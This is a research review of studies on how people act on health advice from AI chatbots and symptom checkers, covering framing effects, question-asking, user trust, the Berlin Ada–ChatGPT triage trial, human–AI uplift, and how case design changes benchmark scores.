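Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether models draw different conclusions from the same evidence when a question is phrased positively or negatively. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions, such as whether a treatment works for a condition and whether it doesn't, and gave eight models both versions with the same summaries of clinical trials. They then had another model classify each reply's conclusion about the evidence.

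When the models answered the same positively framed question twice, the two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time. When one question was framed positively and the other negatively, agreement fell to 72.0%. Framing therefore reduced agreement by about four points, a real but modest effect that is much smaller than the 24% disagreement between two answers to an identical question.

The difference grew to about eight points in four-turn conversations, with 78.4% agreement for repeated positive conversations and 70.7% for opposite ones. The user in these conversations also mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then announced a decision as if the model had recommended it, so the larger effect includes social pressure and weak evidence as well as wording.

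Yun and colleagues detected no difference between the effects of plain and technical language. They report that in an experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues, changes of tone, grammar and demographic cues shifted treatment recommendations by 7% to 9% on average. These results need not conflict, because the two experiments altered different things. Yun and colleagues replaced medical terms with simpler ones in two tidy question templates and supplied the evidence needed to answer. Gourabathina and colleagues tested messier messages, closer to what patients type. MIT News reports that their changes affected advice to female patients more, and that models wrongly told a higher percentage of women not to seek care.

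Clinicians also respond to wording. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared them with models by varying gender and language style in written cases while keeping the clinical content constant. The models changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did.

A remark that plays down the symptoms can have a much larger effect. Hua and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health in which family or friends minimised the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a changed triage recommendation by 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care. Even the lower end of this wide interval is a large shift. Someone whose partner has told them it's probably nothing may well repeat that to the chatbot.

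### Whether it helps for the model to ask questions

Models could ask for the facts people leave out, but this worked badly in an early test. In *MediQ* (2024), Li, Balachandran and colleagues gave models such as GPT-4 a multiple-choice question and only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The models never asked for more unless the researchers gave them the option. When the researchers prompted them to either ask a question or answer, accuracy was 11.3% lower than when the models answered immediately from the same facts.

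Models could perform worse when given a chance to learn more, mainly because they had difficulty judging when to ask and when to stop. Irrelevant material in the conversation also hurt performance, since filtering it out improved the results. When Li and colleagues made the models explain and repeatedly check their confidence before each decision, accuracy rose by 22.3% but remained 10.3% below the level with complete information.

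More recent models still gather facts poorly. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) had 15 models interview simulated patients based on 1,387 exam cases. The models' diagnoses were 13 to 39 percentage points less accurate after an interview than when they received the full record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, for example, fell from 63.5% to 24.7%. Between 90% and 99% of the questions were relevant, but the models collected only 10% to 37% of the facts in the record. Accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns.

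Models that collected more facts were not reliably more accurate. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest accuracy after interviews, 42%, but collected only 14% of the facts. HuatuoGPT collected the most facts, 37%, and its accuracy was 36%. Accuracy depends on finding the few facts that distinguish one condition from another. It was also 7 to 8 points lower when the simulated patient spoke like someone with the least education than when it spoke like someone with the most, although the underlying medical facts were identical.

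These results don't settle whether asking still lowers accuracy, because Mohamed and colleagues compared interviews with answers based on the full record, not with immediate answers based on the same limited facts. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It showed models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each of 50 synthetic cases, for a total of 200 situations. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. Qwen 3.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra all chose the same action in only 63 of the 200 situations, so there was little agreement on when a question was needed.

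Yang and Wu also compared the fact Qwen chose to ask about with one picked at random from those still hidden. Qwen gave a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of cases after learning the fact it chose and 38.1% after learning the random one, a difference that chance could explain with only 105 comparisons. When Qwen did commit to a diagnosis, it was right about equally often in both conditions (65% and 67%), so choosing the fact may have made it more likely to commit but no more accurate when it did.

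They also ran Qwen on the same situations with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, compared with 78 correct and 30 wrong when it could also ask for more evidence. This resembles the older result, since the option to ask led to 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones overall. Part of the drop in correct diagnoses comes from the test's design. Qwen asked for more in half of the situations where it already had all the evidence, and those attempts ended without a diagnosis because there was nothing left to reveal, whereas a real patient could have answered another question.

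The evidence that asking still backfires in 2026 therefore comes from one fairly small model in a restricted test. There is broader evidence that models often fail to ask for the decisive fact, which happened in both the vomiting case and the interviews by Mohamed and colleagues. Counting a chatbot's follow-up questions would not reveal that failure.

People seem to like it when an AI asks for context before answering. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that does this. They had 130 people try it and the ordinary version, in random order, on their own health questions. Participants rated the questioning version as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. Some of the preference may be due to its layout, which showed its current best answer in a separate column. The researchers measured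 ratings rather than whether the advice was right, and in the Oxford trial users' opinions poorly predicted their decisions.

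## How people choose among and act on the suggestions they get

After a model mentions the right condition, the user still has to pick it out, believe it and act on it. In the Oxford trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those suggestions were on the doctors' lists. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Bean and colleagues conclude that people may not be able to identify the best of a model's suggestions.

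Per 100 conversations, the models made on average 221 suggestions, about 75 of them correct, and participants listed 133 conditions. Picking 133 of the suggestions at random would have given about 45 correct conditions (34%). Participants listed about 51, so their own judgement added only about six. If they had listed the same number of conditions but included all 75 correct suggestions, 56% of their listed conditions would have been correct.

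This comparison is rough because some of the conditions people listed came from their own knowledge, and the count of suggestions may include conditions the model mentioned only to rule out. Still, because the marking did not penalise wrong guesses, a participant who listed every condition the model named would have scored about 69%, twice what participants achieved.

People who leave a correct suggestion out of their answers may not recognise that it fits the symptoms better than the others, may recognise this but distrust chatbots, or may believe a wrong suggestion instead. The remedies differ, since a more persuasive model would help people who distrust good advice but harm people who believe bad advice. The Oxford answers look the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need experiments in which they know whether each piece of advice was right.

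### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US adults eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had degrees but no medical jobs, and they could follow links or search Google before accepting or rejecting each answer.

One group of 48 people saw the answers with no indication of how certain the model was. They agreed with it 82.0% of the time when it was right and 47.2% of the time when it was wrong. Their average confidence was 4.2 out of 5 for the right answers and 2.8 for the wrong ones, so they could often sense that something was off. They were still more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

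The Oxford task was probably harder, because participants had to compare several plausible conditions rather than accept or reject one answer. Even so, they were more confident in their choice of care when it was correct.

Even physicians often misjudge a model's advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers with and without a model's help. Physicians who were wrong on their own adopted the model's correct advice only 64.3% of the time, and those who were right on their own resisted its wrong advice only 64.6% of the time.

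### Confident wording, citations and warnings

One participant in the Oxford study explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". An earlier experiment, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), measured how an answer's opening words affect whether people rely on it. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's".

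Models are often overconfident about wrong answers, so sounding certain is not a reliable sign that they are right. Citations can mislead in a similar way. The physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole change.

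Showing people the model's uncertainty did not help much either. Villavicencio and colleagues gave their other three groups an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the most uncertain words. None of these made people's final answers more accurate. Highlighting words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and scoring the reasoning steps led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches. The model's uncertainty estimates were often overconfident, so better estimates might have helped more.

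General warnings lower trust without showing people when to rely on the model. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 people in which explaining the risks of language models reduced trust in them, particularly when the risks concerned health. The explanations did not make participants more confident about deciding when to rely on the models. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without benefiting.

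People pay some attention to the reasons a model gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted poorly justified moral advice from an AI. But a well-argued mistake is harder to spot than a bad argument, and someone with no medical knowledge may have trouble judging whether an explanation of flank pain makes sense.

### How often people follow or check the advice

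In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers about their health searches over the past year. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot, 12 (about 19%) reported cross-checking the information and 30 (about 48%) reported following the advice. Of the 291 who had used search engines, 49% reported cross-checking what they found and 63% reported following it.

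The survey included so few chatbot users that the true share who cross-check could be from about 11% to 30%, and the share who follow the advice from about 36% to 60%. It also predates much of the growth in chatbot use. Still, it suggests that many users neither check the advice nor follow it, possibly because they distrust it or because they were just curious and had no decision to make.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or, in the control group, hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, including 73.0% of those who had talked about health. Among people who described very serious problems, 62% reported following it. Participants followed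 consequential advice about as often as trivial advice.

However, 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, after a chat about hobbies. The 16-point difference is therefore a better measure of the effect of asking for help than the 75.6% figure. Some people may also have counted things they already planned to do. The advice was rarely harmful, but it may not have been the best advice for each person. Following it brought no lasting improvement in well-being over the control group.

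How much people say they trust chatbots depends heavily on who is asked and how. In a KFF poll from early 2026, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health advice, another third distrusted it, and the rest did neither. Users probably reported less trust in the Gallup poll partly because it included a neutral answer.

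Participants in the Oxford trial were told to use a chatbot whether or not they would normally have done so. Given the KFF figures, some of them probably distrusted it from the start. Distrust may therefore have led to more wrong answers in the trial than it does among people who choose to ask a chatbot.

Trust ratings also do not reliably predict what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People may hold firmer views about giving money than about an unfamiliar pain, so medical advice could well have more influence.

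### The Berlin trial

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, studied what people do with a recommendation about where to seek care. They compared ChatGPT with Ada, a symptom-assessment app that had been among the most accurate in earlier tests. They interviewed 24 people and ran a randomised experiment with 600 others.

Both parts used 27 cases based on descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care, once before seeing any advice and again afterwards.

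The interviewees were family, friends and people in the researchers' wider networks, and 17 of them had a university degree. Each person used ChatGPT or Ada on one case while thinking aloud. People who felt sure of their first judgement, often because they had once had similar symptoms, saw little reason to consult anything. Those who did consult a tool compared its advice with what they already knew, accepted it readily when it fitted, and looked for more information when they were still unsure.

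Some participants found the advice too general. One complained that ChatGPT recommended a doctor's appointment especially if the symptoms were new or getting worse, although the description already covered this. Others liked ChatGPT's conversational manner, which made them trust it more. Several people trusted Ada because they assumed an approved medical device must draw on reliable medical data. They also found it helpful that Ada gave the likelihood of each condition, for example, that 4 in 100 people with those symptoms have it.

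A long list of possible conditions could push people towards more urgent care. One participant was fairly sure a case was not urgent but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Others responded to conflicting or overwhelming information by deciding to see a doctor quickly. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but it means a reply can change someone's decision without helping them understand the problem.

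In the experiment, the researchers entered the symptoms themselves and showed participants only the results. Three people separately entered each case into Ada, and the researchers used the recommendation that most of them received. They gave ChatGPT the whole case and asked how urgent it was and whether to see a doctor. Participants' input couldn't affect the advice, so the experiment isolates what happens after the reply. The 301 people who saw Ada's results improved from 53.2% to 64.5% correct, while the 299 who saw ChatGPT's answer barely changed, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

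| Correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor needed, not an emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Based on the percentages, Ada's group made 34 more correct choices after seeing the advice, 29 of them in self-care cases. ChatGPT's group made about eight more correct choices in the cases that needed a doctor or emergency care, but ten fewer in the self-care cases. These changes nearly cancel out, so ChatGPT's overall result doesn't show the shift towards more urgent care. The improvements in emergencies could be due to chance, since only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case.

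Ada had solved 19 of these 27 cases, or 70%, in an earlier test, so its interaction gap was about 6 percentage points. Its uplift over people's own first judgement was about 11 points. The gap would probably be larger if people entered their own symptoms. The study also had no group that reconsidered the cases without advice, although the comparison between Ada and ChatGPT doesn't depend on one.

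Kopka and colleagues also report how often people switched to the right choice after correct advice, which would help to separate distrust from confusion, but their figures are inconsistent. They count 170 people in Ada's group who were initially wrong and received correct advice, when only about 141 people in that group were initially wrong. For ChatGPT, they give 38 out of 52 as 57%, but it is 73%. The more reliable finding is that most people kept their first choice, 73% with Ada and 83% with ChatGPT. Many of them were already right, so this alone is not evidence of distrust.

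### Whether Ada's single recommendation made the difference

Ada gave a single recommendation about care, whereas ChatGPT wrote free text that people had to interpret. A clear recommendation is easier to act on than several paragraphs, especially paragraphs with conditional advice such as "go to hospital if". This may explain why more people changed their minds after seeing Ada's results than after seeing ChatGPT's.

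Of the 50 people who changed their minds after using ChatGPT, 39 chose more urgent care. With Ada, 48 chose less urgent care and 32 chose more urgent care. If people had merely found ChatGPT's answers hard to use, their choices should have stayed about the same or shifted in both directions, so the shift toward more urgent care suggests that the content of the advice mattered at least as much as its format. ChatGPT probably sent too many people with minor problems to a doctor, and the researchers' question may have encouraged this by asking directly about seeing a doctor.

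People also trusted the two tools' medical knowledge to different degrees, and only one of the tools gave probabilities. A study could isolate the effect of format by showing one group Ada's recommendation in its usual format and another group the same recommendation rewritten as a chatbot reply. Without that comparison, the trial supports using an accurate app over the version of ChatGPT available in March 2024, but not the broader claim that structured advice works better than conversation.

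Ada is not typical of symptom checkers either. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that apps' accuracy at choosing the level of care ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%. Language models ranged from 57.8% to 76.0%, and people without medical training from 47.3% to 62.4%. An app with accuracy near 11.5% could easily make its users' decisions worse, however clearly it presented its recommendation.

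### Whether the model is responsible for what the reader does

A developer could object that it is unfair to count a reader's mistake against a model that named the right condition, just as an encyclopedia entry isn't wrong because someone misread it. Readers are free to ignore good advice, and sometimes they have reasons they haven't told the model.

The purpose of advice is to help a particular person decide what to do. A doctor whose patients regularly went home with the wrong idea would have good reason to explain things differently, even if every sentence had been accurate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) defines the standard as whether the interaction "supports appropriate decisions in the patient's circumstances".

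The Berlin trial gives this reply some empirical support. The researchers randomly assigned people to Ada or ChatGPT, so the two groups were comparable, and their first choices were about equally accurate. They ended up 10 points apart because of what they were shown. Readers' own habits can't explain the difference, and developers can change what readers see.

The user-assisted score does not show whether the model or the user is responsible for an error, though, and a developer could raise it in undesirable ways. If a model is right more often than its users, making it sound more certain could improve their average score while leading more of them to accept its worst mistakes. Reporting how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, as Villavicencio and colleagues do, would reveal this.

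## Whether people do better with AI than without it

People using a model can be less accurate than the model alone and still decide better than they would without it. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they saw an AI system's prediction. The system alone was right 73% of the time, so the interaction gap was 4 percentage points and the uplift was 14. In a similar experiment with photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone, the system scored 73% and the two together scored 90%. The gap was negative, probably because people who knew more than the system could tell when to overrule it.

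*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, all published before the models in the Oxford trial came out. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. In the experiments where the AI alone beat people alone, people with AI scored 0.74 standard deviations above people alone and 0.54 below the AI. Very roughly, using the AI closed a little over half of the gap between people alone and the AI alone.

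The gap matters most when the AI could do the job by itself. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the AI alone is more accurate, it is unclear why a person should take part, unless there are legal or ethical reasons. A website could let software screen its hotel reviews, but someone with chest pain still has to decide whether to call an ambulance. Without a chatbot, that person would search the web, ask a relative or guess. So for health advice, the uplift matters more than the gap, which is mainly useful to developers trying to improve the conversation.

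### Four combinations of gap and uplift

Both large and small gaps can occur with or without uplift. Two of the examples below come from the Oxford trial. Another comes from *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), in which Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses with them.

| Combination | Example | Interaction gap | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, no uplift | Oxford trial, naming conditions | at least 60 points | about −13 points |
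| Large gap, positive uplift | Average where the AI beat people alone, from Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.54 standard deviations | 0.74 standard deviations |
| Small gap, positive uplift | Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first, from Everett and colleagues | 2 points | 10 points |
| Small gap, no uplift | Oxford trial, choosing care with Llama 3 | about 5 points | about 2 points |

No agreed line separates a large gap from a small one, and the row in standard deviations is an average over many different tasks. But the problems in the two Oxford rows need different remedies. A better conversation could have greatly helped people name conditions. In choosing care, Llama 3 alone scored less than 7 points above the control group, so even a perfect conversation would have helped its users only a little.

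Small leads like this were common among older models. In their review of 19 studies, Kopka and colleagues also compared accuracy by how urgent the cases were. Language models correctly identified 94.1% of the cases that needed a doctor but were not emergencies, while people without medical training identified 70.8%. The two groups were about equally accurate on emergencies, at 66.7% for the models and 67.9% for people. The models were far worse on cases that needed only self-care, identifying 10.8% while people identified 35.6%, because they advised almost everyone to see a doctor.

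The mix of cases can therefore determine whether a model has any advantage over the public to pass on to users. With equal numbers of the three kinds, these averages give the models 57% and the public 58%. If half the cases need a doctor and the rest are split evenly, the models lead by 66% to 61%. The averages come from different studies, so the exact figures mean little, but adding more colds and sprains could eliminate a small uplift.

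### Medical students with ChatGPT

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) report the largest improvement from AI in a recent medical trial. They randomly assigned 68 students at Marburg University in Germany to diagnose three written cases with or without ChatGPT-4o. Both groups could use books and websites, and nearly all students used Google. Those with ChatGPT put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group. ChatGPT's own first suggestion was correct 71.6% of the time, so the students who used it also did better than the model alone.

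The three cases were granulomatosis with polyangiitis (a rare inflammation of the blood vessels), lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. The published percentages make it possible to work out how the 34 students with ChatGPT did on each:

| | ChatGPT's first suggestion correct | Students with ChatGPT correct | Control group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood vessel disease and lupus together | 67 of 68 | 61 of 68 | 14 of 68 |
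| Rheumatoid arthritis | 6 of 34 | 18 of 34 | 19 of 34 |

On two of the cases, ChatGPT was almost always right and the students usually accepted its answer. None of the control group identified the blood vessel disease. On the arthritis case, about a 20-year-old woman, ChatGPT was mostly wrong and usually suggested a form of arthritis that begins in childhood. The students beat ChatGPT overall only because of this case, even though using it made their answers less accurate. All 34 students had answered the case once before using ChatGPT, and 25 were right, compared with 18 afterwards. The number who chose the childhood disease rose from one to 13.

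The students' medical training seems to have mattered mainly when the model was wrong. Two students who had correctly chosen rheumatoid arthritis asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the childhood disease it had suggested, then kept their own answer. A member of the public would be unlikely to think of that question. The control group scored zero on the blood vessel disease, which suggests that the students knew little about it themselves, though their training may have helped them see that ChatGPT's explanation fitted the case.

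The trial can't show how much of the 45-point uplift came from the students' training, because it also removed one of the main difficulties the Oxford participants faced. The students had to enter the complete case with a standard prompt, and staff made them redo it if they left anything out. The prompt asked for five possible diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation. Roemer and colleagues think the prompt probably helped, and say the results may overstate how well people would do with their own prompts. A trial that gave students and members of the public the same cases, and let half of each group type whatever they liked, would separate the effects of training and procedure.

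The size of the uplift also depends on how the diagnoses are marked. Two rheumatologists rated each one as correct, plausible or incorrect. If plausible first diagnoses also count as successes, the students with ChatGPT scored 86.3% and the control group 77.5%, so the uplift shrinks from 45 points to 9. Much of the uplift therefore came from ChatGPT moving students from a plausible diagnosis to the correct one. In a clinic, that might change the treatment, or it might make no difference to a patient who would see a specialist next anyway.

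In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, medical students used the symptom app Ada on the same three cases, and it did not significantly improve their diagnoses. In the Berlin trial, Kopka and colleagues found that Ada helped the public choose the right level of care and ChatGPT did not. The tasks, users and tool versions differed, so the trials do not show that either tool is more helpful overall.

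### Doctors, and practice with the model

Doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4 in an early trial, although they should gain at least as much as students if medical training is enough to turn a model's knowledge into better decisions. In the trial, published in 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six cases, either with GPT-4 and their usual resources or with the usual resources alone. The doctors earned marks for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence they cited for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, and so about 14 points higher than the doctors who used it.

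Everett and colleagues tried to close that gap, using the same cases and marking scheme. They showed doctors how to paste the whole case into the model. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before answering. Others answered first, then pasted in their answers with the case and received a comparison of their opinion with the AI's that pointed out disagreements. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%), based on 30 of its answers.

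This time, therefore, working with the model closed most of the gap between the doctors and the model. The comparison of opinions may have helped, but so may the instruction to paste in the whole case, and many doctors had already used chatbots by the winter of 2024–25. The trial can't separate these explanations because no group used ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues had also told the model to analyse each case independently, but saw signs that the doctor's answers influenced its analysis when it received them together with the case. This could make the model less likely to catch a doctor's mistakes.

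In later studies, clinicians mostly did better with AI than without it, but results are mixed on whether they improve on the AI alone. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, doctors scored an average of 28.97 alone and 33.62 with AI on five cases, while the AI alone scored 33.80. The doctors' scores varied about half as much with AI. Roemer and colleagues cite a large study of primary care in Kenya in which clinicians with AI support made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials of clinicians and found that those with AI did not consistently beat the AI alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

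Practice with the AI is another kind of training, but few experiments have allowed for it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed. Only ten had a condition where participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, people working with the AI tended to outperform the better of person or AI alone by 0.3 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range includes zero. When they received explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations.

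No experiment in the set randomly assigned feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, since people can hardly learn when to trust an adviser if they never find out when it was wrong. This is a particular problem for health chatbots, because a headache that goes away after a night's sleep will seem to confirm the advice to rest, whether or not the advice was sound.

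### What people would have used instead

The uplift a trial finds for a chatbot depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Suppose 60% of people choose the right care with a chatbot, 45% with no help, 55% with an ordinary web search, and 60% with a search page that includes an AI-written answer. The chatbot's uplift is then 15 points over no help, 5 points over ordinary search, and zero over the search page with the AI-written answer.

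Comparing AI with no help makes sense when people would otherwise have nothing to consult. The Oxford trial doesn't allow that comparison, because everyone in its control group could search the web. It therefore offers little direct evidence for Bean and colleagues' advice that people rely on their own judgement rather than a chatbot.

Several trials compare people's answers after using AI with their own first guesses, so each person is compared with someone of exactly the same ability. In the rheumatology trial, 73.5% of the students given ChatGPT diagnosed the arthritis case correctly before using it and 52.9% did afterwards, a drop of about 21 points. Their final score was only 3 points below the control group's 55.9%. The groups had only 34 students each, so the students who received ChatGPT may have started out better at this case, which could explain why the two comparisons differ.

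The same imbalance may have inflated the trial's main result. Students with ChatGPT had 7.0 times the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with the control group, and 4.4 times the odds compared with their own earlier answers. Both increases are large, and their ranges of uncertainty overlap, but 4.4 may be closer to what ChatGPT added.

Asking for a first guess also has drawbacks. People who answer twice get extra time and might have improved without any help. Someone who has already committed to an answer may also be less willing to take advice than someone who asks the chatbot straight away. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between doctors who answered first and doctors who saw the AI's opinion first, but the second group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. A before-and-after design could therefore overstate or understate the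 benefit of AI, and the best remedy is to add a group that answers twice without AI.

Search engines are becoming harder to use as a comparison, because many now put an AI-written answer above the links. Researchers can switch these answers off to measure what AI adds to older web search, or leave them on to measure what a chatbot adds to the search page people see today. The uplift will probably be smaller with the answers on, even if the chatbot is just as good, because the control group also gets some help from AI.

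### Trials with newer models

None of this shows whether the Oxford result still holds for current models. In a newspaper report republished by The Star, OpenAI said its internal data show that its newer models make far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. That would increase the models' lead over people who don't use AI, but the Oxford users did not benefit from the models' large lead in naming conditions.

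One of the Oxford researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Some of those studies had no human users, so they can't measure whether people do better with AI than without it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, for example, compared the replies of OpenAI's health product to 60 scripted cases with doctors' judgements.

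The trial best suited to answering this question ran in China in 2025, but its researchers do not appear to have published the results. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases. They listed up to three possible causes and chose one of four levels of care, from immediate treatment to managing at home. They then used either a search engine or DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and answered again. The researchers also gave the cases to four models and 33 experienced physicians.

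This design would provide almost every comparison at once: people with the model, people with a search engine, each group's own first guess, the models alone and doctors. It also avoids two weaknesses of the Oxford trial. Participants could list no more than three causes, so if the researchers held the models to the same limit, longer lists would not give the models an advantage. With 48 cases and about 66 people per case in each group, the researchers could check whether models and their users get the same cases wrong. Some participants used a reasoning model, DeepSeek's r1, whereas the Oxford trial included no reasoning models.

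The registry entry also gives reasons for caution. Syfrah (2025) reproduces it in more detail and shows that the researchers registered the trial in November 2025, more than four months after it ended, so we can't tell from the entry whether they chose their main outcomes before seeing the data. They excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. Using a chatbot may well take longer, but if hasty people also answer less carefully, the stricter limit would remove more of them from the DeepSeek group and make DeepSeek look better. The researchers also excluded people who answered "don't know", which is a reasonable answer from someone the tool didn't help. People in the search group could not use chatbots, but the entry does not mention AI-written answers on the search pages.

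A smaller trial in Lahore began recruiting in July 2026 and should finish in July 2027. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes the plan for 220 participants. Half will use ordinary GPT-4o, and half will use a version that first asks about the person's symptoms, then lists possible conditions with their likelihoods and recommends a level of care. Both groups can also search the web, with AI-written answers switched off.

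The Lahore trial may show whether a better-structured conversation reduces the losses seen in the Oxford trial. But everyone in it will have GPT-4o, so it won't show whether people do better with a chatbot than without one. The Oxford trial also already tested GPT-4o. No completed randomised trial seems to have given members of the public scripted cases and compared a 2026 model with what they would otherwise use.

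## How case writing, answer format and grading change a scenario score

No trial of current models among the public has finished, so judgements about today's chatbots rest mostly on scripted scenarios. A scenario score depends not only on the model but also on which cases the testers use, what form they require the answer to take and how they grade it. Each of these choices can change the score substantially before any user is involved.

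### Cases from textbooks and cases from patients

One of the 45 cases that Semigran and colleagues assembled in 2015 describes a man with a swollen eye who has "localized tenderness to palpation and erythema". A person at home with a swollen eye would not have been examined and would not use those terms.

In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) took their cases from patients instead. They followed the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who argued that researchers should sample test material from the situations they want to draw conclusions about. The facts in a real situation are related in ways that a case writer can easily disrupt. Chest pain with shortness of breath most likely means a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old, so a writer who changes only the patient's age may also change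 the right answer.

The researchers downloaded two weeks of posts (8,794) from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. They removed duplicates and long posts, then drew posts at random until they had filled quotas based on the symptoms people usually enter into symptom checkers. They went through 526 posts to find 45 suitable ones. They kept the patients' wording, except to correct typing errors and add metric units. Two physicians then agreed on the right level of care for each case.

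The researchers gave these cases to 12 symptom checkers, five language models from late 2023 and 198 people without medical training. The table shows each group's accuracy on the 2015 cases, then on the patients' cases.

| | Symptom checkers | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 48.9% → 67.8% | 57.8% → 67.6% | 60.9% → 62.4% |
| Emergencies | 54.4% → 75.0% | 66.7% → 50.0% | 67.5% → 78.6% |
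| Doctor needed, not an emergency | 60.6% → 76.4% | 88.0% → 95.3% | 68.4% → 73.2% |
| Self-care | 31.7% → 46.8% | 18.7% → 6.2% | 46.7% → 34.6% |

The language models scored 10 points higher on patients' own descriptions, but the different mix of cases could account for nearly all of that increase. The percentages imply that the new set has two emergencies, 30 cases that need a doctor and 13 that need only self-care, whereas the 2015 set has 15 of each. The models were already good at sending people to a doctor, and the new set has twice as many cases where that is right. If their accuracy at each level of care had stayed the same, the new mix alone would have raised their average to 67.0%.

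The mix explains only about 3 of the symptom checkers' 19 points. However, two students entered each new case into each symptom checker, and the researchers counted the case as correct if either student got the right answer. Only one person had entered the old cases, about three years earlier. The symptom checkers may therefore have gained from the second attempt or from updates, as well as from the patients' wording.

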